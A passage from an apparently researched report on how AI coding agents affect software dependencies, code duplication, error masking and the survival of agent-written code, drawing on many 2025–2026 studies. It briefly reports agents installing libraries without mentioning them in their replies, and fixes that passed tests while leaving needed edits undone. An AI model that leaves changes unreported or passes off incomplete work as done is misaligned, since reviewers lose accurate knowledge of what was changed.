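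Vercel responded by switching to other people's image decoders instead of writing its own, and it used AI to help make the change. The decoders are written so that memory errors of this kind should not occur, and they run in isolation from the rest of the program. Next.js 16.5 (2026), released on 2 December, includes an experimental version of this change. Agents reduce the work of leaving a library as well as of replacing one. Lovable (2026), which sells an AI tool for building applications, moved its own website of about 850,000 lines off Next.js one section at a time. Agents did most of the work, and the move caused one 11-minute incident.

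Malicious packages are a separate danger. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) notes that attackers publish them under names that programmers are likely to type or guess, such as a slight misspelling of a popular library. An agent can add to the risk by installing a library without mentioning it in its reply, so anyone who does not read the change itself may learn about the library only from a later security audit.

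### Padding, dates and signatures

Whether to write or import a function depends largely on how completely someone can check it and on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a shop wants to print invoice number 42 as 00042:

```
function padInvoice(number) {
  let text = String(number);
  while (text.length < 5) text = "0" + text;
  return text;
}
```

Any programmer can read this in a few seconds and test it with a short number, a five-digit number and a longer one. If it is wrong, some invoices will look odd. Importing a package for this would save almost no work, and whoever controls the package could later publish a version that steals customers' data. The shop should write this function itself or, better, use JavaScript's built-in `padStart`.

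Now suppose a payment company sends the shop a message saying that a customer has paid. The message carries a digital signature to prevent forgery. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signature is a pair of numbers, r and s, and the shop's code must first reject any pair that contains a zero. If the code skips that step, it can accept a forged message with the signature (0, 0). The calculation divides by s, and some ways of computing that division return zero when s is zero. The final result can then also be zero, which matches r, so the code accepts the message. Tests with genuine messages would still pass, and so would a test that checks whether the code rejects a genuine signature with one digit changed. The shop should therefore import a well-known cryptography library, even if an agent could write a replacement quickly.

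Dates are somewhere in between. 2026-12-05T09:30:00Z and 2026-12-05T10:30:00+01:00 are the same moment, and the international standard allows many other forms, so a home-made date parser will probably miss some. A project that already has a date library doesn't need a second one. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for agents that includes a task of this kind. The agent passes if it uses the project's existing date library and fails if it adds another or writes its own. In the task involving signatures, home-made cryptography counts as unsafe even if it works.

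### What agents choose

In new projects, agents increasingly write their own code. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" and recorded whether it chose an existing tool or wrote its own code. Custom code made up 12% of the choices in February. Their firm then repeated the requests with newer models, in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*:

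| Share of choices that were custom code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 57% |
| Form validation | 18% | 48% |
| Authentication (logins) | 52% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 34% |

For payments, Fable 5 chose Stripe every time. In the login figure, "custom" often means only that the agent did not choose an outside product. The custom logins for Python projects in the February study, for example, still imported libraries for the cryptography. Some of Fable 5's custom code was a stopgap, because the obvious service required an account that only a person could open. All 16 of the caches it wrote itself came with a note naming Redis, a widely used storage program, as the later replacement. Amplifying sells such studies to toolmakers, and its results cover only small new projects.

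The evidence from existing projects is older and less consistent. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests written by agents added a new library. Singla and colleagues drew on the same collection and counted over ten times as many additions, so the 1.3% is probably too low. Their counts still suggest that agents show restraint, since agents added or updated about one library per pull request and people about six. However, a few very large changes could account for much of the gap, and the two groups may have had different tasks. Lulla and Zhang have planned what they say will be the first controlled experiment on the subject.

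Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the library versions agents chose had publicly known security flaws, compared with 1.64% of those people chose. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' flawed choices. This part of the problem is easy to solve, because an automatic check against a list of known flaws would catch these versions before anyone merges the change.

### Paying the maintainers

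A library gets other users' fixes only if somebody maintains it. Koren, Békés and colleagues argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) that agents weaken the reasons to maintain one. Much open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, earns its makers money or reputation when people read the documentation, ask questions and discover paid extras. When an agent installs a library, the person using the agent does none of this. If usage doubled but the share of users who visited the project's site fell to 30% of its earlier level, a project that depended on visitors would lose 40% of its income.

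In the economists' model, developers build a package before they know how good it will be, then publish it only if the expected return covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. When each user brings in less, fewer packages are worth publishing. Because new packages are built from existing ones, the loss affects other packages too, and it can outweigh the benefit of faster programming. Their main example is Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, while the toolkit was more popular than ever. That fits the model, but one company's figures cannot establish how much of the fall AI caused.

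The same paper, however, predicts more and better open-source software if only professional developers use agents and the people who use the finished software still deal with it directly, because development gets cheaper and income survives. Projects could also find other ways to earn money, but the paper estimates that income per user would have to stay very close to today's level to prevent a large decline.

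vinext adds a further worry. Developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that good documentation and tests make a project easier to copy, and that Cloudflare could not have managed without those of Next.js. A company that pays for a free framework by selling hosting now has a reason to keep its tests private, which would make the framework harder for everyone else to check.

Vite's developers have found one solution. *Announcing Vite+ 1.0* (Lichter, MK and colleagues, 2026) reports that their company, VoidZero, is joining Cloudflare, which now has its own product to protect. Few other maintainers can expect such an offer. Koren and colleagues count 392,828 JavaScript projects that at least one other project depends on.

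## Duplicated code in GitClear's record of 623 million changes

A library lets thousands of projects share one piece of code. Inside a single project, programmers follow a similar rule, "don't repeat yourself" (DRY), which Andrew Hunt and David Thomas named in *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999). They meant that a system should state each fact or rule clearly in one definitive place, as LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) explains. Many programmers take the rule more narrowly, as advice against similar-looking lines.

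Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return goods and gives businesses 30 days to pay an invoice. The number 30 appears twice in the code, but for two rules that can change separately. If a programmer replaces both with one shared constant and the shop later extends returns to 60 days, businesses also get 60 days to pay. The return period may also appear in a confirmation email and on a help page. Neither shares a line with the code that accepts returns, yet all three state the same fact, and if someone changes only the code, the email and help page will be wrong. A tool that looks for similar text will miss this kind of repetition, and it will flag some similar code that states different facts.

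### Copies that drift apart

Before coding agents existed, researchers had found evidence both for and against copying code. Part of the evidence against it comes from *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and two colleagues, 2009), which traced 107 faults to inconsistent changes in copied code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as proof that such changes are a primary source of defects. That overstates the finding, because a count of 107 doesn't show how many faults had other causes.

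However, Kapser and Godfrey documented in 2008 that programmers sometimes have good engineering reasons to copy code. A team that needs to support a new printer might copy the code for an old one and adapt it. The team can then change the new code without any risk to people who own the old printer.

It can be hard to tell a harmless copy from a dangerous one. Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, give an example from doccano, a tool for labelling text, that dates from before ChatGPT. Two functions delete whatever items the user has selected, and they are nearly identical. Simplified, the lines that matter are:

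```
Labels:    filter(id in selected).delete()
Comments:  filter(id in selected, user = current user).delete()
```

Only the second copy checks that the items belong to the person deleting them. The difference is probably deliberate, because a team shares its labels, while a comment belongs to its author. But the code would look the same if someone had fixed a security flaw in one copy and forgotten the other. To find out, a maintainer has to know who should be allowed to delete labels, and the code doesn't record that.

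### How GitClear sorts changed lines

GitClear sells software that measures programming work from the history in a repository. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, explain how it sorts the lines in each commit, a set of changes that a programmer saves together:

- Added: a new line.
- Deleted: a line that someone removes and does not restore for at least two weeks.
- Updated: an existing line in which about three words or fewer change.
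- Moved: a line that someone cuts from one place and pastes unchanged into another file or function.
- Copied: a line that appears with identical content in several files or functions within one commit.

A smaller category covers find-and-replace edits. GitClear ignores trivial changes such as spacing. It measures churn separately, as the share of lines that someone reverts or substantially revises within two weeks of pushing them to the shared repository.

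GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse because a programmer who wants to use an existing function on a second page often has to move it to a shared file first. Between 2020 and 2023, moved lines fell from 25.0% to 16.9% of all changes, while copied lines rose from 8.3% to 10.5%. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) reported that copied lines had exceeded moved lines for the first time.

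GitClear's 2026 study, made with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev reports these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of five or more meaningful lines | +81% |
| Moved code | Moves of existing code, as a sign of refactoring | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates and deletions of code that nobody had touched for over 12 months | −74% |
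| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses signs of unexpected input | +47% |

The figures show programmers adding new code beside the old instead of building on it. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that it becomes painful to have "five different implementations of the same thing that are similar yet different". He also saw some signs that these trends were flattening, since duplication had not risen as much as before and churn had risen only somewhat.

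The duplication figure does not continue the earlier series. The 2024 report counted single lines and only covered copies made within one commit, so it would have missed an agent duplicating a function that had been in the repository for years. The 2025 report reported a fourfold rise in "code cloning", which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 81% by 2026 unless the two reports measured different things. Some of the published numbers are also forecasts. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* puts copied lines at 18% of changes in 2025, but the report it summarises used data up to 2024 and projections for 2025.

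### Heavy users of AI

The yearly trends mix people who use AI with people who don't. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) separates the two groups with usage records from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data covers 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial companies in the last four months of 2025. Heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, where "durable" is GitClear's own estimate of substantial, lasting change. They also had about nine times the churn.

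Most of the gap in output probably comes from who the heavy users are. They committed code so often that Harding suspects many of them are senior engineers, although GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* acknowledges that nobody directly measured experience. Startups adopt AI early, and the median startup developer writes 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. People may also use AI most in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build. Harding therefore compared regular users, the second-heaviest group, with their own work in the same weeks of 2024. Their output had risen only about 25%.

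Duplication looks less worrying when regular AI users are compared with non-users than it does in the yearly trend. Regular users had 4.2 times the output and copied 4.1 times as many lines, so they copied no more for each unit of work. Harding attributes this to experienced developers noticing and removing repeated code, and he predicted that duplication would get worse as junior developers took up AI during 2026.

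Churn grew faster than output, from 9 lines a week among non-users to 87 among regular users. But churn is an ambiguous measure, because it rises when plans change and when someone sends every draft to the shared repository instead of polishing the same code privately. The ninefold gap also comes from comparing different people, which badly exaggerated the effect on output.

### Other explanations for the trend

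GitClear has a commercial reason to publish worrying numbers, since managers who worry about code quality may pay to measure it. Harding admits that the company's earlier findings supported AI's sceptics more than its enthusiasts, but the January study also reported large benefits. A more serious problem is that the 2026 figures compare one year with another, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them.

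The decline in moved code began too early for AI to explain all of it. Moved lines fell from 24.8% of changes in 2021 to 20.5% in 2022, a relative drop of 17%. Harding and Kloster assume that 5% to 10% of developers used Copilot in 2022. If those developers had been typical in other ways and had stopped moving code altogether, the share of moved lines would have fallen by no more than about 10%.

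Moved code can also become a smaller share of changes without anyone refactoring less. Suppose 17 of every 100 changed lines are moves. If agents nearly quadruple the other changes while the team moves as many lines as before, the share of moved lines drops by 70%. GitClear's earlier reports used shares of this kind. If the 2026 report did the same, some of its most striking figures may largely reflect a large increase in new code.

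The figure for old code has the same weakness, because new projects contain no code over a year old to update. Leaving old code alone can be sensible if it works, but it isn't always safe, as the old security flaws in Next.js showed.

Independent studies disagree about duplication. Huang and colleagues examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a popular Python project, and compared each new function with all the functions already in the repository. They used a model that represents what code does as a list of numbers, so functions can count as similar even if they are written differently. They scored each pull request by the similarity of its closest match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's 0.15, which suggests that agents more often rewrote something that already existed. However, a pull request with many new functions has more chances of a close match, so part of the difference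 may come from agents receiving tasks that required more new functions.

Huang and colleagues also used software to judge the emotional tone of reviewers' comments across a larger collection of Python projects. Reviewers were, if anything, slightly more positive or neutral about agents' work than about people's. Tone is a crude measure of whether a reviewer noticed a duplicate, but this result suggests that the repetition caused little annoyance.

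Marchezan and colleagues compared 50 long-lived open-source projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026 and found no such trend. All of the projects showed traces of agents by 2026. The median share of duplicated lines in those three years was 6.4%, 6.25% and 6.35% in Java projects, and 3.35%, 4.3% and 3.55% in Python projects. None of these changes was statistically significant. The study also counted "code smells", which are patterns that an automatic checker associates with poor maintainability. The projects had 7% fewer of them per function in 2026 than in 2021.

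GitClear and Marchezan's team could both be right, because GitClear looks at changes, while Marchezan and colleagues looked at whole programs, which consist mostly of old code. The median Java project in their sample grew by about 6% a year between 2024 and 2026. If 6.25% of its old code was duplicated and the rate in new code was 81% higher, the overall rate would have risen only to about 6.8%. A sample of 50 varied projects could easily miss such a small rise. Duplicates are also most likely to get caught in established projects with several main authors, and a company with one hurried team may do much worse.

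The choice of agent matters too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from people working in the same repositories. The agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance. An industry-wide average may therefore be a poor guide to a particular team's results.

It is also unclear whether the extra code has caused more faults. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that last change only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This is good evidence against a large increase in bugs made by agents, but it covers only fixes made by people. Over half of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixes, so agents may have repaired many of their own mistakes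 before a person had to.

Developers' ratings of how easy their code is to understand and modify rose by 3.8% at more than 500 companies between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to the newsletter Engineering Enablement. Their confidence that their changes would not break anything fell by 6.1% over the same period, although the two ratings had usually moved together. Copies of code that developers don't know about could explain the difference, since each piece of code looks clear on its own, but so could a larger number of changes.

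### Whether agents update every copy

If agents never missed a copy, q would be zero in the formula for the cost of duplication, and the rule would only save effort.

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the closest available test in *Beyond Accuracy*, giving four agents 404 real bugs in Java and Python programs, each of which needed edits in at least two places. Claude Code fixed 93% of them and Codex 87%, while the two weaker agents fixed fewer than half. Claude Code fixed every bug whose edits all belonged in one small area, but 87% of those whose edits were scattered across the repository. Codex fixed 73% of the scattered ones.

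Most of these bugs involved related edits rather than copied code, but one closely resembles the duplication problem. The fix, in a Java library named Jackson, took 26 edits in 16 files, and part of it was replacing one way of reading an error message with a safer one. Claude Code changed 3 of the 16 files. Codex changed 4 files, 2 of them the wrong ones. Another agent made 51 edits, all in one file. Nashid and colleagues concluded that the agents worked on the code in front of them and failed to make the change everywhere else it was needed.

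These agents used models from 2025, and current models would surely do better. A team can also avoid the problem by giving agents every file in turn, as Bun's port did. Nashid and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent making repeated edits should first search for every place that might need the change, then check each one off. Such a search costs almost nothing, and few programmers would have the patience to do it by hand for every small fix.

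A search works best when the copies look alike. People usually copy and paste, but Huang and colleagues expect language models to write the same logic again in different words. If sales tax is 20%, one function might calculate the price as `net * 1.2` and another as `net + net / 5`. When the rate changes, an agent that searches for `1.2` will find the first and miss the second. GitClear's count of repeated lines would also miss this duplication. So agents may update people's copies very well but have more trouble finding copies written by other agents.

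The tests often won't reveal a missed copy either. In the study by Nashid and colleagues, a bug counted as fixed if all the tests passed. Claude Code fixed 93% of the bugs by that measure, but it changed every file that the original developers changed in only 66% of them. Many of its shorter fixes were correct, because a bug can have several solutions, but others may have left a fault in code that no test reached.

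Later code may also depend on a shared definition. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example from parse_crontab, a Python project. Its developers made a change that defined certain names for a whole file. An agent's version of the same change passed the tests but left those names undefined, and when later code used them, 8 of 10 tests failed. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code were working from the developers' version. In a real project, they would have seen the agent's version and written code that worked with it.

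Copying code can spread faults as well as preserve them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that agents read existing code before they write more, so each security flaw can be repeated in new code. A team that fixes the original flaw then has to find the code that repeats it.

A single shared function is still worth having for rules that matter, such as tax rates and permissions, because nobody has to find every copy when a rule changes. It also takes less work to create than it used to. The case for sharing code between similar-looking screens that may develop differently was always weaker, and it was partly about saving typing, which agents now do.

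### Code that hides its own errors

Error masking is a different kind of problem, because it does harm even if the code appears only once. When a program meets something it cannot handle, it normally raises an error, which stops the current task unless some other code catches it. Here is a function that catches too much:

```
function taxRate(country) {
  try {
    return rates[country].percent;
  } catch {
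    return 0;
  }
}
```

Suppose the table of rates lists Britain as "GB", but a new order form sends "UK". The missing entry causes an error, which the `catch` block turns into a tax rate of zero. Every British order goes through, and nothing appears in the error log. If the shop takes 40 such orders a day and each should include $15 of tax, it will owe $54,000 after 90 days, and it may not be able to collect the money from its customers.

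Without the `try` and `catch` lines, the first British order would have failed, and the shop would probably have learned of the problem that day. An agent can correct either version in a minute, but masking the error allows more damage before anyone notices the problem. Masking also makes duplication more dangerous, because if someone adds a country to one copy of the table and forgets another, the second copy keeps returning zero instead of failing.

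Harding told LeadDev that writing code that never fails visibly is a shortcut. Handling input properly takes an agent time and tokens, because it has to work out what might arrive and what should happen in each case. GitClear counts `catch` blocks, operators that quietly skip missing values, and placeholder functions that suppress warnings about unexpected input. It found 47% more of these in 2026 than in its base year.

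Some of that increase may be good engineering. If a shop's "customers also bought" panel fails to load, the page should leave it out and let people continue shopping. Harding complains that maintainers must later work out which blocks had a reason and which were only convenient. An automatic check can help by rejecting any block that catches an error without recording it. With that rule, the tax function would at least have logged an error for every British order, though someone would still have to decide that a missing tax rate should stop the sale.

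## How long agent-written code lasts after it is merged

Teams test and review code before merging it because a fault does more harm once customers depend on the program. Many managers take churn as a sign that a team merges too early, because if developers keep rewriting last week's code, it probably wasn't ready.

Nagappan and Ball found in 2005 that relative churn, the amount of changed code compared with the size of the component, predicts how many defects the component will have for its size. When each rewrite took days, programmers rarely rewrote working code without a reason. Repeated changes usually meant that they had misunderstood the problem or that it was unusually hard, and both also lead to defects.

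Cheap drafts could weaken the link. Suppose an agent builds a page where a shop's business customers can see their invoices, and the team merges it. Developers may then change the page for several reasons:

- Exploration: the team tries the page for two days, dislikes the layout and has the agent write a different one.
- Extension: customers ask for a column showing their own order numbers.
- Repair: the page shows the wrong due date.

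Churn figures such as GitClear's don't distinguish between exploration, extension and repair. The main expense of exploration and extension is labour, which is now cheap, and a team that explores more may end up with a better page. Only repair means that somebody merged a fault, which may have done harm before anyone fixed it.

### Following 854,139 lines

Researchers can follow agents' code because many agents leave traces, such as settings files or a line that names the agent as co-author of a change. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Adoption was higher among younger projects, but otherwise large and mature projects used agents about as much as small ones. A good deal of this code is therefore going into programs that people expect to keep.

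*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is the most thorough study of what happens to agent-written code after it is merged. It covers 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. Agents submitted 1,470 of the pull requests and people submitted 1,332. All the lines were merged between late December 2024 and July 2025 and tracked to the end of 2025.

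The same team had already used these pull requests in *Will It Survive?* (2026) to test what it called the "disposable code" hypothesis, that people merge agents' code quickly and then soon change or delete it. The team found no support for this, but some of its other results depended on how it counted, so it reanalysed the data in 88 ways.

The researchers call GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code supervised agents because a developer usually starts and reviews their tasks. They treat Devin separately because it takes on whole tasks by itself.

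### Survival curves and hazard ratios

A line's survival is the time from its merge until somebody changes or deletes it. Most lines were still unchanged when the study ended, so nobody knows how long they will last, and an average would be misleading. A survival curve avoids this problem by counting each line only for as long as it was observed. Suppose researchers follow 100 lines and count the days from each line's merge. By day 10, developers have changed 10 of them, so the curve falls to 90%. Another 30 lines were merged only 20 days before the study ended, so they drop out of the calculation after day 20. On day 30, developers change 6 of the 60 lines still under observation, which is a tenth of them, so the curve falls by a tenth, from 90% to 81%.

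A hazard ratio compares two curves using one number. If 2 in every 1,000 previously unchanged human-written lines are modified on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.75 for agents means that 1.5 in every 1,000 previously unchanged agent-written lines are. A ratio below 1 therefore means that agent-written code lasts longer than human-written code, and a ratio above 1 means the opposite.

Rahman and colleagues analyzed 644,177 lines of code, excluding generated files and third-party code. Thirty days after merging, 90.4% of people's lines were unchanged, compared with 88.8% of the supervised agents' lines and 88.2% of Devin's. After about 45 to 60 days, the agents' lines were more likely than people's to be unchanged. By the end of 2025, 25.0% of people's lines had changed, compared with 20.1% of the supervised agents' and 21.5% of Devin's. Relative to people's lines, the hazard ratios were 0.89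 for the supervised agents and 0.90 for Devin. These ratios are averages over the whole period, so they don't show that agents' code changed slightly sooner at first and less often later.

### Lines that change together

Lines in one project tend to change together, so having so many lines makes even a small difference look more certain than it is. For example, ten repositories might each have 1,000 agent-written lines. In one of them, a developer runs a tool that reformats all the code, and in the other nine nobody changes anything. In total, 1,000 of the 10,000 lines have changed, or 10%. A formula that treats each line as a separate piece of evidence puts the true rate between 9.4% and 10.6%. But a single commit made all of those changes, and the data effectively contain only ten observations, one for each repository. Another ten repositories might easily include zero or two such commits,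 and the rate would then be 0% or 20%.

Lines in the same repository can change together, so statisticians cluster the calculation by repository to allow for this. Clustering widens the range of plausible values for Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. Devin's code could therefore be changing at less than half the rate of people's code or at nearly twice the rate.

### Results of the 88 analyses

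Rahman and colleagues varied how they tracked lines, which files they included, what counted as a change, and whether each line, each block of lines or each pull request had equal weight. They also compared agents' code either with human code from every repository or only with human code from the same one. Each row of the table covers 22 analyses, with clustering by repository:

| Agents' code compared with human code | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
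|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, all repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, same repository | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, all repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, same repository | 0 | 22 | 0 |

To see how often such results arise by chance, the researchers repeated the analyses 500 times, each time shuffling the labels that recorded who had submitted each pull request. Fewer than 1 in 100 shuffles gave as many favourable results as the supervised agents had. Devin's three unfavourable results were about what chance would produce. Ignoring clustering would have made Devin's code appear to change sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons across all repositories.

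The "supervised agents" category is mostly Copilot. Copilot's hazard ratio within the same repositories was 0.65, and it was the only agent whose code clearly differed from people's. Codex's ratio was 0.83, but the range of plausible values included 1. Claude Code contributed only 31 pull requests, too few to draw any conclusion.

Copilot's code may have lasted because it was good, or because developers gave Copilot tasks whose results rarely need changing. New files and tests tend to stay unchanged for longer, and supervised agents wrote more of both, though this did not explain the whole difference. Reviewers had also rejected the worst work before it was merged, and they reject agents' pull requests more often than people's. The comparison of Devin with people in the same repositories is also weak because only 31 repositories contained code from both, so the study could have detected only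 a difference of about threefold or more.

### One very large pull request

Devin's results are so unstable largely because of one pull request to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files. It added 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and fewer than 5% of the added lines changed before the end of 2025. When every line counts equally, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90, but leaving out this pull request raises it to 1.42. The ratio is 1.19 when every pull request counts equally and 1.56 when every block of lines does. All three weightings are valid, but counting by pull request is more useful for predicting how a typical contribution will fare, and counting by line for predicting how much of the program will change.

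Some tools overcount changes because they identify a line by its position in the file, so they record a change whenever somebody inserts a line above it. Rahman checked 300 lines by hand and found that only 36% of the changes reported by this method were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows each line as it moves.

Including generated files distorts the comparison nearly as much. People's pull requests contained almost all of the generated and third-party code, most of it in one bundled file that a tool rewrites as a whole. With such files included, 46.5% of people's lines seemed to have changed instead of 25.0%, and the hazard ratios for both kinds of agent fell to about 0.4. Agents' code therefore seemed to last far longer than people's, for a reason unrelated to code quality.

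### Why other studies disagree

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They compared agents' lines with people's lines in the same repository and clustered the results. Overall, the two changed at similar rates, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 for agents' lines and a plausible range of 0.85 to 1.45. For changes that corrected something, however, the ratio was 1.49.

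Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, checked whether every line in a commit was unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits were slightly more likely to remain unchanged than those of any of the five agents studied.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) counted later commits to 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the people's files.

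*Not All Agents Are Equal* counted the commits to each merged pull request's most-changed file over the following 90 days and divided by the size of the pull request. Claude Code had the least churn by this measure, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for pull requests written by people. Most of that gap comes from the difference in pull request size. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so both were typically followed by between two and three commits.

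Rahman and colleagues applied approximations of these methods to their own data and looked for a single choice that would change each result:

| Study | Result for agents' code | Same method on Rahman's data | Effect of one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Similar rate of change, but 1.49 for corrections | Similar rate of change | Corrections: 0.68 or 1.37, depending on who or what labels them |
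| Popescu and colleagues | Changes sooner for every agent | Changes sooner for Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, but later for Codex and Copilot | Within the same repository, only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
| Sawada and colleagues | Fewer later commits | Fewer for supervised agents, slightly more for Devin | The share of commits made by people depends on the unit and the period |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Least churn for Claude Code, less than people for Copilot and Cursor | Less for Codex and Copilot | After allowing for differences between repositories, no agent differs |

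The studies' results therefore differ largely because they use different methods. The fairest comparisons, those within the same repository, mostly find little difference in how often agent-written and human-written code is changed.

This may not hold for a particular project. In wandb/weave, one of the repositories Rahman and colleagues studied, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of people's. In another, lyqht/mini-qr, 73% of the agents' lines changed, compared with 1% of people's, though the agents had written only 30 lines there. A team that wants to judge its own agents should use its own history and record why each change happened.

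### Repairs to agents' code

The evidence on bug fixes is more worrying than the evidence on churn as a whole, but less consistent. Xia and Miller found that after 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. The hazard ratio was 1.49, meaning that bug fixes changed agents' lines at about one and a half times the rate of people's. However, the plausible range for that ratio starts at 1.05, only just above no difference.

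The result also depends on how researchers identify repairs. Rahman and colleagues describe a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", which changed 128 lines that Devin had written. Simple rules that look for words such as "fix" count this commit as a repair, but it only restyled the code. When the researchers repeated Xia and Miller's analysis with such rules, agents' code seemed to need fewer corrections than people's. When they used language models to judge each commit, agents' code seemed to need more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's labels matched human judgement very well on a sample of 100 commits, much better than Rahman's simple rules did, so the rules alone are a poor reason to dismiss Xia and Miller's finding.

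Studies disagree on whether agents' code needs more bug fixes than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. But in Sawada's sample, the agents' 508 files received 181 bug fixes and the people's 508 received 284. New features made up 22% of later commits to the agents' files, compared with 15% for people's files. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people, and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely.

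Agents differ greatly in how often their changes are reverted, meaning undone by a later commit. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found a revert after 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. It identified reverts by searching for commits to the same file whose messages looked like reverts, so some of those commits may have undone someone else's change.

Agents' code from 2025 may have needed somewhat more repair than people's, then, but a large difference would probably have shown up more consistently. Counting repairs also misses every fault nobody has noticed. A function that silently fails to charge tax on British orders could stay unchanged for 90 days and look durable. Churn is therefore weak evidence of whether code is correct, and a team learns more by counting repairs and finding out what harm each fault did.

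Little of the measured churn is clearly exploration, partly because these studies don't capture drafts that developers throw away before merging. The closest example is Devin's changes to its own code, which it usually made within days of the merge. Rahman examined a sample of 20 and judged that 14 continued the original task or a series of similar ones. Much of this would look like a problem under a two-week measure of churn, although Devin may just have been finishing its work in several steps.

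### Who changes agents' code

Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the commits that changed agents' lines. For code that people had written, the shares were even higher, at 93% and 97%. So in 2025, people still did most of the work of maintaining agents' code, which fits the assumption in Shore's model that maintenance falls on people.

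Two results seem to contradict this. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that had written the code also made 70% of the confirmed fixes, but fixes are less than half of the later work on agents' code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to lines written by agents. They counted lines instead of commits, and treated a commit as an agent's if it named an agent as co-author. Neither choice makes nearly as much difference in Rahman's data, so a better explanation may be that Xia and Miller's study ran later, until May 2026, when agents were probably doing more maintenance.

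The shares for people are probably also too high. Developers can turn off the lines that name an agent, and Codex often leaves no name on a commit, which is why Sawada and colleagues excluded it. When a developer asks an agent for a fix and commits it under their own name, these studies count the work as human.

Most of the agents in these studies are now old. Rahman, Sawada and *Not All Agents Are Equal* used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests that ends in the summer of 2025. Mazloomzadeh's data runs to November 2025, and Popescu's agents are probably from 2025 too. Even Xia and Miller's data ends in May 2026. The relative popularity of some agents has also changed. In the first half of 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only 6 of Rahman's 215 repositories. Newer agents should make fewer mistakes, but teams may also give them harder tasks and read less of their code.

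Xia and Miller found that agents' lines changed more often relative to people's in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The relative rate was about 6% higher for each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, which may be an effect of people reading less of the code. The link was barely statistically significant, and together all the project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

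## Code structure and documentation in OpenAI's million-line product

Anyone who changes old code has to work out what else depends on it. Programmers make this easier by dividing a program into modules, parts that the rest of the program uses only through a few agreed functions. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives the classic advice on where to divide. Parnas recommends listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and building each module to hide one of them from the other modules (passage read aloud by Normand in a podcast episode named after the paper). Programmers often made one module for each step in a flow chart instead, which Parnas thought was almost always a mistake.

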